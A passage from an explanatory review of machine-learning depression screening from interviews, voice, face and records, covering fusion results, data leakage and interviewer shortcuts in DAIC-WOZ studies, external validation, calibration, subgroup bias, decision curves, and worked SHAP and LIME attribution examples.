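A simple model gives an idea of how much improvement to expect. Suppose that the scores from each stream follow a bell curve in depressed people and another of the same width in everyone else. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

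d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.50 gives a distance of 0, and an AUC of 0.71 gives 0.78. If the streams make independent errors, the best possible weights give a combined distance of √(d₁² + d₂² + …). Equal weights on k streams give (d₁ + d₂ + …) / √k.

For the four streams in the worked case, the best weights would give an AUC of 0.77 and equal weights 0.745, compared with 0.71 for text alone. If the other three streams were pure noise, averaging them with the text would lower the AUC to 0.61, so adding a weak stream with equal weight can make a system worse.

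Hamza-Cherif and Settouti compared single and combined streams under strict rules and also measured how much data leakage can inflate results. They divided the 180 DAIC-WOZ participants into five groups and tested each group with models trained on the other four. The late-fusion model gave equal weight to words, face and voice. They then trained new models on 189 E-DAIC interviews in which a hidden person controlled the virtual interviewer, and tested them on 86 other people questioned by a fully automatic interviewer.

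| Inputs | DAIC-WOZ macro-F1 | DAIC-WOZ AUC | E-DAIC macro-F1 | E-DAIC AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 0.519 | 0.567 | 0.657 | 0.710 |
| Face (two models on DAIC-WOZ) | 0.522 and 0.539 | 0.568 and 0.558 | 0.530 | 0.515 |
| Voice | 0.528 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.569 |
| Words and face, late fusion | 0.446 | 0.552 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Words and voice, late fusion | 0.481 | 0.562 | Not reported | Not reported |
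| All three, late fusion | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.621 | 0.676 |
| All three, early fusion | 0.542 | 0.547 | Not reported | Not reported |

Adding the voice to words and face raised macro-F1 from 0.446 to 0.532. The three-stream model was right about 25 people whom the two-stream model misclassified, and wrong about 9 whom the two-stream model got right (p = 0.010). But each stream alone scored about as well as all three together, so adding the voice mostly recovered what combining words and face had lost. The two-stream model's AUC was close to those of the single streams, which suggests that its lower macro-F1 came more from the cut-off than from the ranking. The researchers chose each cut-off using only 36 people. All the AUCs on DAIC-WOZ were between 0.52 and 0.57, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

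On the 86 new participants, text alone had an AUC of 0.710, against 0.676 for all three streams together. Under the simple model, equal weights on streams with AUCs of 0.710, 0.515 and 0.569 should give about 0.67, and the best weights would give only 0.72. The combined model found a larger share of the depressed participants but also raised more false alarms. In 1,000 people with a prevalence of 8%, it would find 58 of the 80 depressed people and wrongly flag 387 people, whereas text alone would find 47 and wrongly flag 242. The researchers had to use different facial and voice measures because the original ones weren't available for these interviews, which may partly explain why those streams were so weak.

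Cenacchi and colleagues also found no gain in accuracy from combining streams. They sorted people into five levels of depression and three of post-traumatic stress disorder. For depression, accuracy was 0.862 with text alone and 0.852 with all three streams. The face alone reached 0.413, worse than putting everyone in the largest category (0.46). However, they report that the combined model had smaller errors on a continuous severity scale and was more useful across a range of thresholds.

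Their high accuracies are doubtful, however, because the same person could be in both the training and the test data. They pooled 405 records from DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, but E-DAIC includes the DAIC-WOZ interviews, and the two together cover only about 275 people, so roughly 130 records must be repeats. The paper describes keeping each participant's data in one group, but the published algorithm divides the records by severity label alone. Overlap between the groups would help explain why accuracy with five categories was so much higher than the 0.59 that Hamza-Cherif and Settouti got with two.

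*Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz, 2025) reports the strongest result in favour of late fusion. The researchers took a weighted average of the outputs of three models trained on DAIC-WOZ, then corrected its calibration. The combined AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.60 for the model based on words, 0.57 for the one based on measures calculated from the sound and transcript, and 0.42 for the one based on raw sound.

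A gain this large is hard to explain. Under the simple model, the best possible combination of three such streams would reach about 0.64, even if it reversed the scores of the raw-sound model, which did worse than guessing. Streams can do better if their errors happen to cancel, but the test group had only 47 people, about 14 of them depressed, so chance probably played a large part. The combined model also found all the depressed men but only 14% of the depressed women.

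### Adding patient records to speech and behaviour

No published study appears to have combined medical records with both speech and behavioural data from the same patients. Weber and colleagues mention "structured clinical information" in their abstract, but these data are features calculated from the interviews, not patient records.

The Behavioral Risk Index, proposed by Mann and colleagues, would add up weighted weekly scores for behaviour, self-reports, and signs of distress that a language model finds in text. Logistic regression would set the first weights from past PHQ-9 scores, and clinicians would then adjust them. The design is partly circular because the self-report inputs include PHQ-9 answers, so the regression would put most of the weight on the questionnaire and very little on the phone data. The researchers call the index a conceptual framework. They checked that existing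 datasets contain suitable kinds of data, but they didn't test the score on patients. *SAHAY*, a proposal for preventing suicide in India, would combine health records with social media posts and people's reports during daily life. It is also a design without results.

The closest evidence is from *Beyond the Clinic* (2025), which added data from wearable devices to health records but included no speech. The AUC rose from 0.767 with records alone to 0.825 with both for major depression, and from 0.792 to 0.848 for generalised anxiety disorder. The gains were larger for some physical conditions, such as high blood pressure (0.721 to 0.829). However, the researchers also changed how they represented the records in that comparison, so the wearables may not account for the whole gain.

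These gains are more convincing than most results from recorded interviews, because records and step counts come from different sources and probably share fewer errors than the words and sound of one conversation. If the AUC of 0.825 and the 0.842 that Norbury and colleagues reported for speech both held in the same patients, with independent errors, the simple model would predict a combined AUC of 0.91. The real figure would probably be lower, because people who move less may also speak more slowly, and the speech study left out many of the doubtful cases that a clinic would have to assess.

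## Testing the risk score

The predictive model gave the 52-year-old patient a risk score of 0.34. Before anyone relies on that number, the developers need to know how well the model works for people whose data played no part in building it. A sound test runs in this order:

1. Divide the participants, not their recordings, into a training group and a test group.
2. Create any synthetic samples, and choose the model and its cut-off, using the training group alone.
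3. Test the finished model on patients from another site.
4. Check calibration by comparing predicted risks with how often the condition occurred.
5. Repeat these checks for each sex, ethnic group and language.
6. Use a decision curve to estimate whether acting on the score would do more good than assessing everyone or nobody.
7. Run the model silently on live patients, storing the scores without showing them to anyone.

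Few studies carry out the later tests on this list. In *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 evaluations that had all separated their participants properly. Only 12 tested the model on independently collected data, and only three took place in a working clinic or the community.

### Dividing people, not recordings

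Researchers often cut each interview into dozens of short segments to get more training examples. If they shuffle the segments before splitting them into training and test data, the same person ends up in both. The model can then recognise that person's voice and repeat the label from training, which is a form of data leakage.

In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters if a model is trained on speakers who also appear in the test. They cut the interviews of 189 DAIC-WOZ participants into 6,545 segments, set aside 38 speakers, and used half of those speakers' segments as the test. They then trained each model twice, on 5,117 segments each time. In one version, every training segment came from the other 151 speakers. In the other, 714 came from the unused half of the test speakers' segments.

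When the same speakers appeared in the training and test data, a speech network called wav2vec 2.0 classified 97.7% of the test segments correctly, but its accuracy was only 58.7% without this overlap. About 70% of the participants weren't depressed, so labelling everyone as not depressed would probably have been more accurate than 58.7%. The model trained with the overlap also identified the speaker in 91% of segments, against 2.6% by chance. Penalising the network for keeping information about identity raised accuracy on new speakers only to 62.4%.

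Yeh and colleagues compare the overlap to a clinic that trains a model on a returning patient's earlier recordings. But each DAIC-WOZ participant had only one interview and one label, so recognising the speaker always gave the right answer. A returning patient may have recovered, and a model that recognises her could still label her as depressed.

*Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning* (Danylenko and Unold, 2025) examines how common such mistakes are. A search for DAIC-WOZ studies that estimate depression severity returned 536 records, and 66 papers were relevant enough for a quality check. At least six of the 66 put the same participant in both training and evaluation data, and another 16 described their procedure too vaguely to tell. Only 20 reported results on a held-out test set, and 54 ran their experiment just once.

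In one experiment, a model estimated PHQ-8 scores from the voice. Leakage, meaning that the same people appeared in the training and validation data, cut its average validation error from 5.0 points to 3.6. On participants new to both versions, the model with leakage did worse, with an error of 5.4 points against 5.0. Giving everyone the training group's average score produced an error of 5.1, so even the model without leakage had learned almost nothing. Leakage had a much smaller effect when the model used only the transcript, probably because a few sentences identify a person less reliably than a voice does.

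### Synthetic samples, cut-offs and other leaks

Data from test participants can also leak into training after a correct split. Research datasets contain few depressed people, so developers often create synthetic participants. One method, MixUp, blends the features of two real people. Suppose a healthy person in the training group pauses for 0.4 seconds on average and speaks 160 words a minute, while a depressed person in the test group pauses for 1.0 second and speaks 120 words a minute. MixUp might combine 10% of the first with 90% of the second. The synthetic person then pauses for 0.94 seconds, speaks 124 words a minute and is labelled "depressed", because the depressed person makes up the larger share. A model trained on this sample has been trained on a near copy of the test participant, with the correct label.

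Hamza-Cherif and Settouti tested this mistake deliberately. In the correct version, they split the 180 participants first and blended data only from people in the training group. In the leaky version, the software drew 250 pairs from all participants and kept a blended sample whenever the first person in the pair was in the training group, whoever the second was. On average, this rule would keep about 200 samples. About 40 of them would include a test participant, and in about 10 that person would make up more than 90% of the blend. This is a lot of contamination for a test group of only 36 people.

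The researchers repeated the comparison with five random splits and four ways of combining the streams. The leaky version's macro-F1 was 27 to 33 points higher. That version also had a different number of synthetic samples, some of which entered the data used to choose the cut-off, so the increase reflects the whole faulty procedure, not just the blending.

| Experiment | What leaked | Result with leakage | Result without |
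| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeh and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 | Other segments of the test speakers' interviews | Accuracy 97.7% | Accuracy 58.7% |
| Danylenko and Unold, voice model | Other utterances by the validation participants | Average error 3.6 points | Average error 5.0 points |
| Hamza-Cherif and Settouti, four fusion models | Synthetic samples blended from test participants | Macro-F1 0.79–0.82 | Macro-F1 0.47–0.52 |

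The simplest check is to list the participant number for every training sample, including the two samples used to make each synthetic one, and confirm that none appears in the test group.

Information about the test participants can also leak through the developer's choices. If a developer tries 46 cut-offs on 36 test participants and reports the best, some of the accuracy comes from luck. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti therefore chose the cut-off, and the point at which to stop training, on a separate part of the training group. But they picked their text encoder after comparing five on the same 180 people. The chosen encoder came fourth in cross-validation but first on the held-out participants, with a macro-F1 of 0.679, and they acknowledge that their main results depend on this choice. A cleaner method is to repeat every choice, including the choice of encoder, inside each training group.

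### The interviewer's questions

Even when the split is clean, a model can score well by learning how the interviews were run. In DAIC-WOZ, a hidden person controlled the virtual interviewer, Ellie, and chose her words from 191 set phrases. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained models on Ellie's phrases alone. One kind of model reached a macro-F1 of 0.88 on the 35 development interviews, compared with 0.85 when it used only the participants' words. Another kind reached 0.84 with Ellie's phrases and 0.72 with the participants' words.

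Models using only the second half of each interview reached 0.84, while those using only the first half reached 0.60. In the second half, Ellie asked about past mental-health problems. When people said they had been diagnosed with depression, she asked follow-up questions, such as whether they still went to therapy, and the models learned to detect these questions. That is little help in screening, which is for people who have no diagnosis, and none when a patient records herself alone, as the 52-year-old did.

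In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) found the same shortcut in E-DAIC and in Androids, an Italian dataset with human interviewers. On Androids, one model scored 0.98 using the interviewers' words and 0.79 using the participants'. The shortcut was less dependable on the official DAIC-WOZ test set, where the better interviewer-only model scored 0.62, down from 0.88 on the development interviews. The matching participant-only model fell from 0.85 to 0.59. The researchers chose the settings that did best on the development interviews, which probably explains part of both drops.

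Leaving out the interviewer's turns is easy, but at least 28 of the 66 papers that Danylenko and Unold assessed had kept them. Removing them doesn't fully solve the problem, because the participant's answers may still mention therapy. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) compared passages in which E-DAIC participants talked about symptoms with passages in which the same people talked about other things. The text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher in the symptom passages, while the audio model's barely changed. Talking about symptoms is a legitimate sign of depression, but a model that depends on it may do badly with a patient who spends her two minutes talking about something else.

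Ishikawa and Duke's own best system includes a score from a language model that read the whole interview, including the questions. They argue that the shortcut can't arise because the model wasn't trained on these participants' labels. That rules out a learned link between Ellie's script and the labels, but the model can still tell from the interview that someone has been in therapy. Its AUC of 0.825 may therefore not carry over to people who have never sought help.

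### Rankings and labels in small datasets

Many studies test their models on the same few people. Six of the ten studies in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* used the 275 participants of DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC. The official E-DAIC test set has only 56 people, so one wrong prediction lowers accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

Ishikawa and Duke built 96 models from different combinations of inputs and methods, and ranked them twice, once by cross-validation on 219 participants and once on the official test set of 56 others. The model that ranked first in cross-validation came 20th on the test set, and the one that ranked first on the test set came 41st in cross-validation. No model was in the top three of both rankings. When the researchers resampled the test participants 4,000 times, the model that had ranked first on the test set stayed first only 32%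 of the time. Beating the previous best result by two or three points on this test set is therefore very weak evidence that a model is better.

The labels add to the uncertainty. E-DAIC has 20 records whose official labels contradict their PHQ-8 scores, and five of them were among the 86 participants in Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's final test. Of those 86, 29 were depressed according to their scores and 24 according to the official labels. A model that predicted every PHQ-8 score correctly would have a macro-F1 of only 0.93 against the official labels.

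Studies also differ in whom they include. Yeh and colleagues used 189 DAIC-WOZ participants, and Hamza-Cherif and Settouti used 180. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) leaves out ten sessions with known data faults and gives its cut-off for depression as a score above 10 instead of 10 or more. Results on DAIC-WOZ may therefore be based on slightly different people and different definitions of depression.

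### Testing at another site

Even careful cross-validation tests a model on people from the same study, with the same microphones, questions and recruitment. Ishikawa and Duke ran two published systems, unchanged, on datasets other than the ones on which they had looked nearly perfect. One system used the words of Chinese interviews from the CMDC dataset, and the other used the words and sound of Italian interviews from the Androids dataset.

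| System | Tested on | Macro-F1 | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese, words | New people from the same dataset | 0.95 (F1 for depression) | 0.98 |
| | MODMA, 36 Chinese speakers | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| | PDCH, 62 Chinese speakers, three definitions of depression | 0.13–0.45 | 0.42–0.56 |
| | E-DAIC, 275 English speakers | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Italian, words and sound | New people from the same dataset | 0.96 | Not reported |
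| | CMDC, 78 Chinese speakers | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| | E-DAIC, 275 English speakers | 0.24 | 0.52 |

A model trained on Chinese or Italian words is unlikely to work in English, so the fairest comparisons are between the Chinese datasets. Even there, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.67 at best. That test had only 36 people, so the true AUC could easily be 0.1 higher or lower.

Macro-F1 and AUC can reveal different problems. The macro-F1 of 0.24 on E-DAIC is what a model would score by flagging all 275 people. Sometimes a model still ranks patients fairly well at a new site and only its cut-off is wrong. For example, the sound part of the Italian system had an AUC of 0.77 on the Chinese interviews. A few hundred local patients with known outcomes may be enough to reset the cut-off. If the AUC is close to 0.5, no cut-off will help, and the developers have to retrain the model or abandon it.

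These results fit the drop from 0.93 to 0.63 when Menne and colleagues moved their speech model from one German clinic to another. In the review by Muntean-Codrea and colleagues, nine of the 12 external tests applied a finished model to a second existing dataset. The other three used a separate group of patients recruited for the test, which is more demanding.

### Checking calibration

To check calibration, researchers group patients by predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each group with the share who have the condition. Suppose 200 patients have predicted risks of about 20% and 30 of them (15%) are depressed, while 100 have predicted risks of about 50% and 60 of them are depressed. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points. Their average, weighted by group size, is 6.7 points, an expected calibration error of 0.067. A graph of the groups is more informative because it also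 shows that the model overestimated the lower risks and underestimated the higher ones.

Norbury and colleagues used a separate group of people to correct their model's probabilities. Before the correction, the model's calibration error was 0.060 for depression and 0.090 for anxiety. Afterwards, the errors in the final test group were 0.018 and 0.015. Most studies have too few participants to reserve a group for this, and many don't report calibration.

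Good calibration in a study doesn't guarantee good calibration in a clinic. About 30% of Norbury and colleagues' test participants had the condition. If a model calibrated for that group gives someone a risk of 34%, her odds are 0.34 / 0.66 = 0.515. In a practice where 8% of patients are depressed, the starting odds are 0.087 instead of 0.429, so her odds should be

0.515 × 0.087 / 0.429 = 0.104

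The corrected risk is about 9%, roughly a quarter of the figure on the screen. The correction assumes that only the prevalence has changed. The developers should then check it against local patients, who may also speak or use their phones differently.

Language models need this check even more. The one in Ishikawa and Duke's system gave each participant a "probability" of depression. The cut-off that worked best was about 0.15, although 31% of the participants were depressed, so the probabilities seem to have been too low. A doctor who took them literally would have reassured many depressed people.

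### Differences between groups

A model can be accurate on average but inaccurate for one group. Norbury and colleagues have done the most detailed published check of this for speech. Their "difference in error rates" compares two groups on how often the model flags people who have the condition and how often it flags people who don't. A value of 0 means no difference between the groups.

| Groups compared | AUC for depression | Difference in calibration error, depression | Difference in error rates, depression | Difference in error rates, anxiety |
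| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | 0.838 and 0.828 | 0.036 | 0.111 | 0.251 |
| White people and everyone else | 0.850 and 0.840 | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.060 |
| British and other accents | 0.835 and 0.846 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.167 |

The AUCs barely differ, but the error rates for anxiety differ by 0.25 between women and men. The model misses a larger share of anxious men than of anxious women, perhaps because anxiety was more common among women in the training data. A lower cut-off for men would find more anxious men but also cause more false alarms among men. Whether to accept the extra false alarms is a clinical decision, and no one would know to make it from the AUCs alone.

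For ethnicity, the error rates were similar, but the calibration difference was the largest in the table for depression, at three times the model's overall calibration error. Some of this difference may be chance, because the comparison group had only 404 people. That group also combines everyone who isn't white, so good results for one ethnic group could hide poor results for another.

Smaller datasets have produced larger gaps. For example, Weber and colleagues' combined model missed most of the depressed women but none of the depressed men. Burdisso and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an imbalance between the sexes in DAIC-WOZ had inflated published results.

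Evidence on language is poor because most studies cover only one language. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues reviewed 37 evaluations, 23 of which used Chinese datasets. The only cross-language test in that review found a large loss of accuracy, and Ishikawa and Duke later found the same. A practice whose patients speak several languages would need to test the score separately in each language.

Labels taken from patient records may also be less accurate for some groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 80 people with depression. Doctors have recorded the diagnosis for 60 people in the first group but only 32 in the second, whose members see doctors less often. A model that flags 45 of the 60 and 24 of the 32 has a sensitivity of 75% in both groups when researchers check it against the records. If it flags nobody else, it has found 56% of the depressed people in the first group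 and 30% in the second. Researchers would have to interview a sample from each group to find this difference.

When a language model extracts features from the notes, developers can add the patient's race or sex to otherwise identical text and check whether the output changes, as Guevara and colleagues did.

### Would acting on the score help?

Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's combined model of words, face and voice did little better than picking people at random, even in a group where 31% were depressed. Among 1,000 patients with a lower prevalence of 8%, a model with the same sensitivity (0.411) and specificity (0.669) would flag 33 of the 80 depressed people and 304 of the 920 others. A positive result would raise a patient's risk of depression from 8% to about 10% (the PPV), and a negative result would lower it to about 7%.

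Accuracy hides this problem. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of spoken and written language and found an average accuracy of 0.80. The average balanced accuracy was only 0.71, although fewer studies reported it.

Decision curve analysis takes the harm of false alarms into account. It starts from the threshold risk t at which a doctor and patient would just consider an assessment worthwhile, and calculates

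net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

where TP is the number of depressed people flagged, FP the number of healthy people flagged and N the number screened. At the practice's threshold of 25%, t / (1 − t) is one third, so three false alarms cancel out one depressed person found. The curve plots net benefit for a range of thresholds. The table gives three points on it per 1,000 people, at a prevalence of 8%, using published or implied sensitivities and specificities.

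| Strategy | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assess everyone | 32 | −22 | −227 |
| Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's model | 17 | −1 | −69 |
| Norbury and colleagues' speech model | 42 | 35 | 8 |
| PHQ-9 | 61 | 53 | 22 |

At a threshold of 5%, Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's model is worse than assessing everyone, and at 10% and 25% it is worse than assessing nobody. It beats both only at thresholds between about 7%, the risk after a negative result, and about 10%, the risk after a positive one. At thresholds outside that range, the result wouldn't change what a sensible doctor does.

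The speech model is useful at all three thresholds, but the PHQ-9 is better at each. The comparison is rough and again favours the speech model, which Norbury and colleagues didn't check against interviews. A full analysis would also adjust each model's cut-off to the threshold, which would improve the weaker results somewhat. Norbury and colleagues recommend using decision curves to choose a cut-off but don't report any curves, and Hamza-Cherif and Settouti say clinical usefulness still needs to be tested.

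### Running the model silently

Stored research data are tidier than data from a working clinic, where recordings fail, records arrive late and patients skip the task. In a silent run, the developers keep the model, the cut-off and the version of the speech recogniser unchanged while they score new patients, whose care continues as usual. Walsh and colleagues tested their suicide-risk model this way at Vanderbilt. None of the 37 voice evaluations reviewed by Muntean-Codrea and colleagues had run an unchanged model on new patients before anyone knew the outcomes.

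Developers can find some problems within days, without needing diagnoses, by checking how many patients get a usable score, which data streams are missing, and what share of patients the model flags. If they expected 248 flagged patients per 1,000 and get 400, the patients or the recordings probably differ from those in earlier tests.

Measuring accuracy takes longer because some patients need a diagnostic interview by someone who doesn't know their score. To estimate a sensitivity of about 0.80 to within 10 percentage points, the developers need about 62 depressed people. At a prevalence of 8%, that means interviewing about 770 patients. They can reduce the number by interviewing everyone the model flags and a random sample of the rest, but the estimate then depends heavily on the few depressed people in that sample. Interviewers also need a plan for anyone they find to be at risk, whatever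 their score.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Two standards cover most of these steps. TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for researchers who publish a prediction model. Its items cover the data source, the participants, the outcome and how researchers measured it, the sample size, the handling of missing data and the model itself. They also cover the model's performance, including any differences between groups, and whether others can get the data and code.

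PROBAST+AI is for people judging a study. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it. The questions cover four areas, which *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* describes for speech models:

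- **Participants and data:** whether the data represent the people who will use the model.
- **Predictors:** whether the inputs will be available when the model has to make its prediction.
- **Outcome:** how and when the researchers measured the condition.
- **Analysis:** sample size, missing data, validation, overfitting and leakage.

The tool also adds questions about algorithmic bias, as *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models* explains. A high risk of bias in any one area gives the whole evaluation a high-risk rating, according to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*.

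Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026) applied the tool to 18 studies of models that combine images with patient text, and rated most of them at high risk of bias (*Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*). Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's study would probably get the same rating despite its careful protection against leakage, because it had only 56 depressed participants for 680 features and no calibration analysis.

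Nobody can judge whether a study is sound unless it is fully reported. Of the 66 papers that Danylenko and Unold assessed, 47 didn't describe the training in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and only ten came with published code.

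## Attributing a score to its inputs with SHAP and LIME

For the 52-year-old patient, SHAP divided the gap between her score and the practice's average among her inputs. The calculation is easier to follow with a third invented patient, whose model has only three inputs: her speech rate (S), how irregular her bedtimes are (B) and her recent visits to the doctor (R).

### How SHAP divides the gap

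Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP divides the difference between a patient's score and the average score among the model's inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

The calculation needs the model's expected output for every combination of known inputs. The software fills in unknown inputs with values from other patients and averages the model's outputs.

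| Known inputs | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 |
| S | 0.20 |
| B | 0.18 |
| R | 0.25 |
| S and B | 0.40 |
| S and R | 0.35 |
| B and R | 0.33 |
| All three | 0.55 |

The average score is 0.10 and the patient's score is 0.55, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.45 among the inputs. How much an input adds depends on which inputs are already known. Speech rate adds 0.10 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.20) but 0.22 if it comes after bedtimes (from 0.18 to 0.40). SHAP averages each input's contribution over every possible order.

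| Order | S adds | B adds | R adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S, B, R | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| S, R, B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B, S, R | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| B, R, S | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| R, S, B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| R, B, S | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The three averages are the SHAP values, and they add up to 0.45. The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

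where M is the number of inputs, T is any set of the other inputs, |T| is the size of that set, and v(T) is the expected score when only the inputs in T are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before i. For speech rate, the formula gives 1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.22 + 1/6 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.22 = 0.16.

Recent visits add 0.15 whatever order the inputs are added in, because their effect doesn't depend on the other inputs. Speech rate and bedtimes add 0.10 and 0.08 on their own, plus another 0.12 when both are known, and SHAP splits that 0.12 equally between them. Suppose the doctor learns that night shifts explain the bedtimes. Subtracting the bedtimes' SHAP value of 0.14 would give a score of 0.41, but the model's expected score without the bedtimes is 0.35.

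Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the contributions and the average score add up to the patient's score.
- **Missingness:** an absent input gets a contribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution doesn't fall.

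The number of combinations doubles with every added input. For the 680 features that Hamza-Cherif and Settouti used, an exact calculation would need 2⁶⁸⁰ expected scores, a number with 205 digits. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Tree SHAP avoids this sampling with a shortcut for models built from decision trees, such as XGBoost.

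### How LIME fits a simpler model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It looks for a simple model g that imitates the complex model f for cases similar to the patient x, by minimising

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L is the size of g's errors, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on how many inputs g may use. When g is linear,

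L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each z is an altered version of the patient, and D is its distance from the real patient. The kernel width σ sets how quickly a version's influence falls as that distance grows. Applying the method to the third patient takes four steps.

1. **Perturb.** The software hides some of her inputs and runs the model on each altered version. With three inputs, there are eight versions, and hiding an input in the same way as SHAP produces the eight scores in the first table. With more inputs, the software draws a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 versions per explanation in their simulated tests.
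2. **Weight by closeness.** Let D² be the number of hidden inputs and σ² be 1.44. The complete patient then has a weight of 1, a version with one input hidden has 0.5, a version with two hidden has 0.25, and the version with all three hidden has 0.125.
3. **Fit.** Weighted least squares gives g = 0.05 + 0.18 S + 0.16 B + 0.15 R, where each letter is 1 if the input is known and 0 if it is hidden.
4. **Read off the weights.** Speech rate gets 0.18, bedtimes 0.16 and recent visits 0.15.

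LIME ranks bedtimes above recent visits, the reverse of SHAP's order. The LIME weights add up to 0.49 instead of 0.45. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to check whether a LIME explanation is complete. The guide recommends LIME for quick explanations of single predictions when Shapley values would take too long to compute.

The two methods are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces SHAP values if the weights are changed to

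π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where k is the number of known inputs and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The formula gives infinite weight to the versions with no inputs or all inputs known, so the fitted model must match the average score and the patient's score exactly. For the third patient, the other six versions each get a weight of 1/3.

### Choices that change the values

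The "other patients" who supply the missing values are called the background data. Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to the risk for each recent visit, and a patient has had six. If the background patients average two visits, SHAP gives her visits a value of +0.08. If they are psychiatric outpatients who average eight, the value is −0.04. Both values are correct, because each compares her with a different group.

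The background also determines the gap between a patient's score and the average. The 52-year-old's score of 0.34 was 0.22 above her practice's average. Against a research dataset with an average of 0.30, it would be only 0.04 above, and her explanation might make her look nearly typical. A screening service should therefore use a background of patients like the ones it screens. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger backgrounds gave more stable values and rankings, and recommends using as many people as computing resources allow, though it tested only one dataset and one model.

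**Correlated inputs.** Suppose slow speakers always have long pauses, and a model uses only the pauses, which raise a patient's score by 0.10. If SHAP treats the inputs as independent, it assigns the whole 0.10 to the pauses and nothing to speech rate. If it accounts for the correlation, it assigns 0.05 to each, because speech rate reveals as much about the score as the pauses do. The first calculation credits only inputs the model uses, while the second can also credit inputs that carry the same information. Lundberg and Lee include correlations in their definition of SHAP but assume independence in their practical methods because this makes the values much easier to compute.

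The independence assumption also means running the model on nearly impossible combinations of inputs, such as very slow speech with barely any pauses. The training data contain no such combinations, so the model's output for them may be meaningless.

**Kernel width and sampling in LIME.** For the third patient, changing only the kernel width changes the ranking.

| Weight of a version with one input hidden | S | B | R | Sum |
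| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (every version counts equally) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 (only close versions matter) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The first row matches SHAP only because no effect in this model depends on all three inputs at once. The linear model fits well in every row, explaining 95%, 96% and 99% of the weighted variation, so fit quality is little help in choosing a width. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) similarly found that sorting numerical inputs into bins changed LIME's attributions but left its measure of local fit almost constant.

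LIME's random sampling adds further variation, and running LIME several times on the same patient shows how much. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that this uncertainty should not be overlooked.

**Grouping.** A separate value for each of the 384 numbers in a text embedding is hard to interpret, so developers add the values up. Some groups are natural. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), which describes a system for detecting cognitive impairment from speech, combines the values for pieces of words into one value per word. The method of adding matters more for a whole modality. Suppose each of the 384 numbers moves the score up or down by 0.001 at random. Ignoring the signs, these changes add up to 0.38, but their net effect is typically only about 0.02. A total that ignores the signs can therefore make a large group of useless features look important. It is cleaner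 to treat each modality as a single input and hide all its features together. Three modalities then need only eight expected scores, as in the worked example.

### Attribution in the leakage-free study

Hamza-Cherif and Settouti applied two attribution methods to their models of words, voice and face. They ran SHAP on an XGBoost model that used all 680 features (early fusion) and added up the absolute SHAP values for each modality. They also measured permutation importance, which is how much worse a model performs when its data are shuffled, for a LightGBM model, also based on decision trees, and for the late-fusion model. For each modality, they shuffled all of its data between the test participants 500 times.

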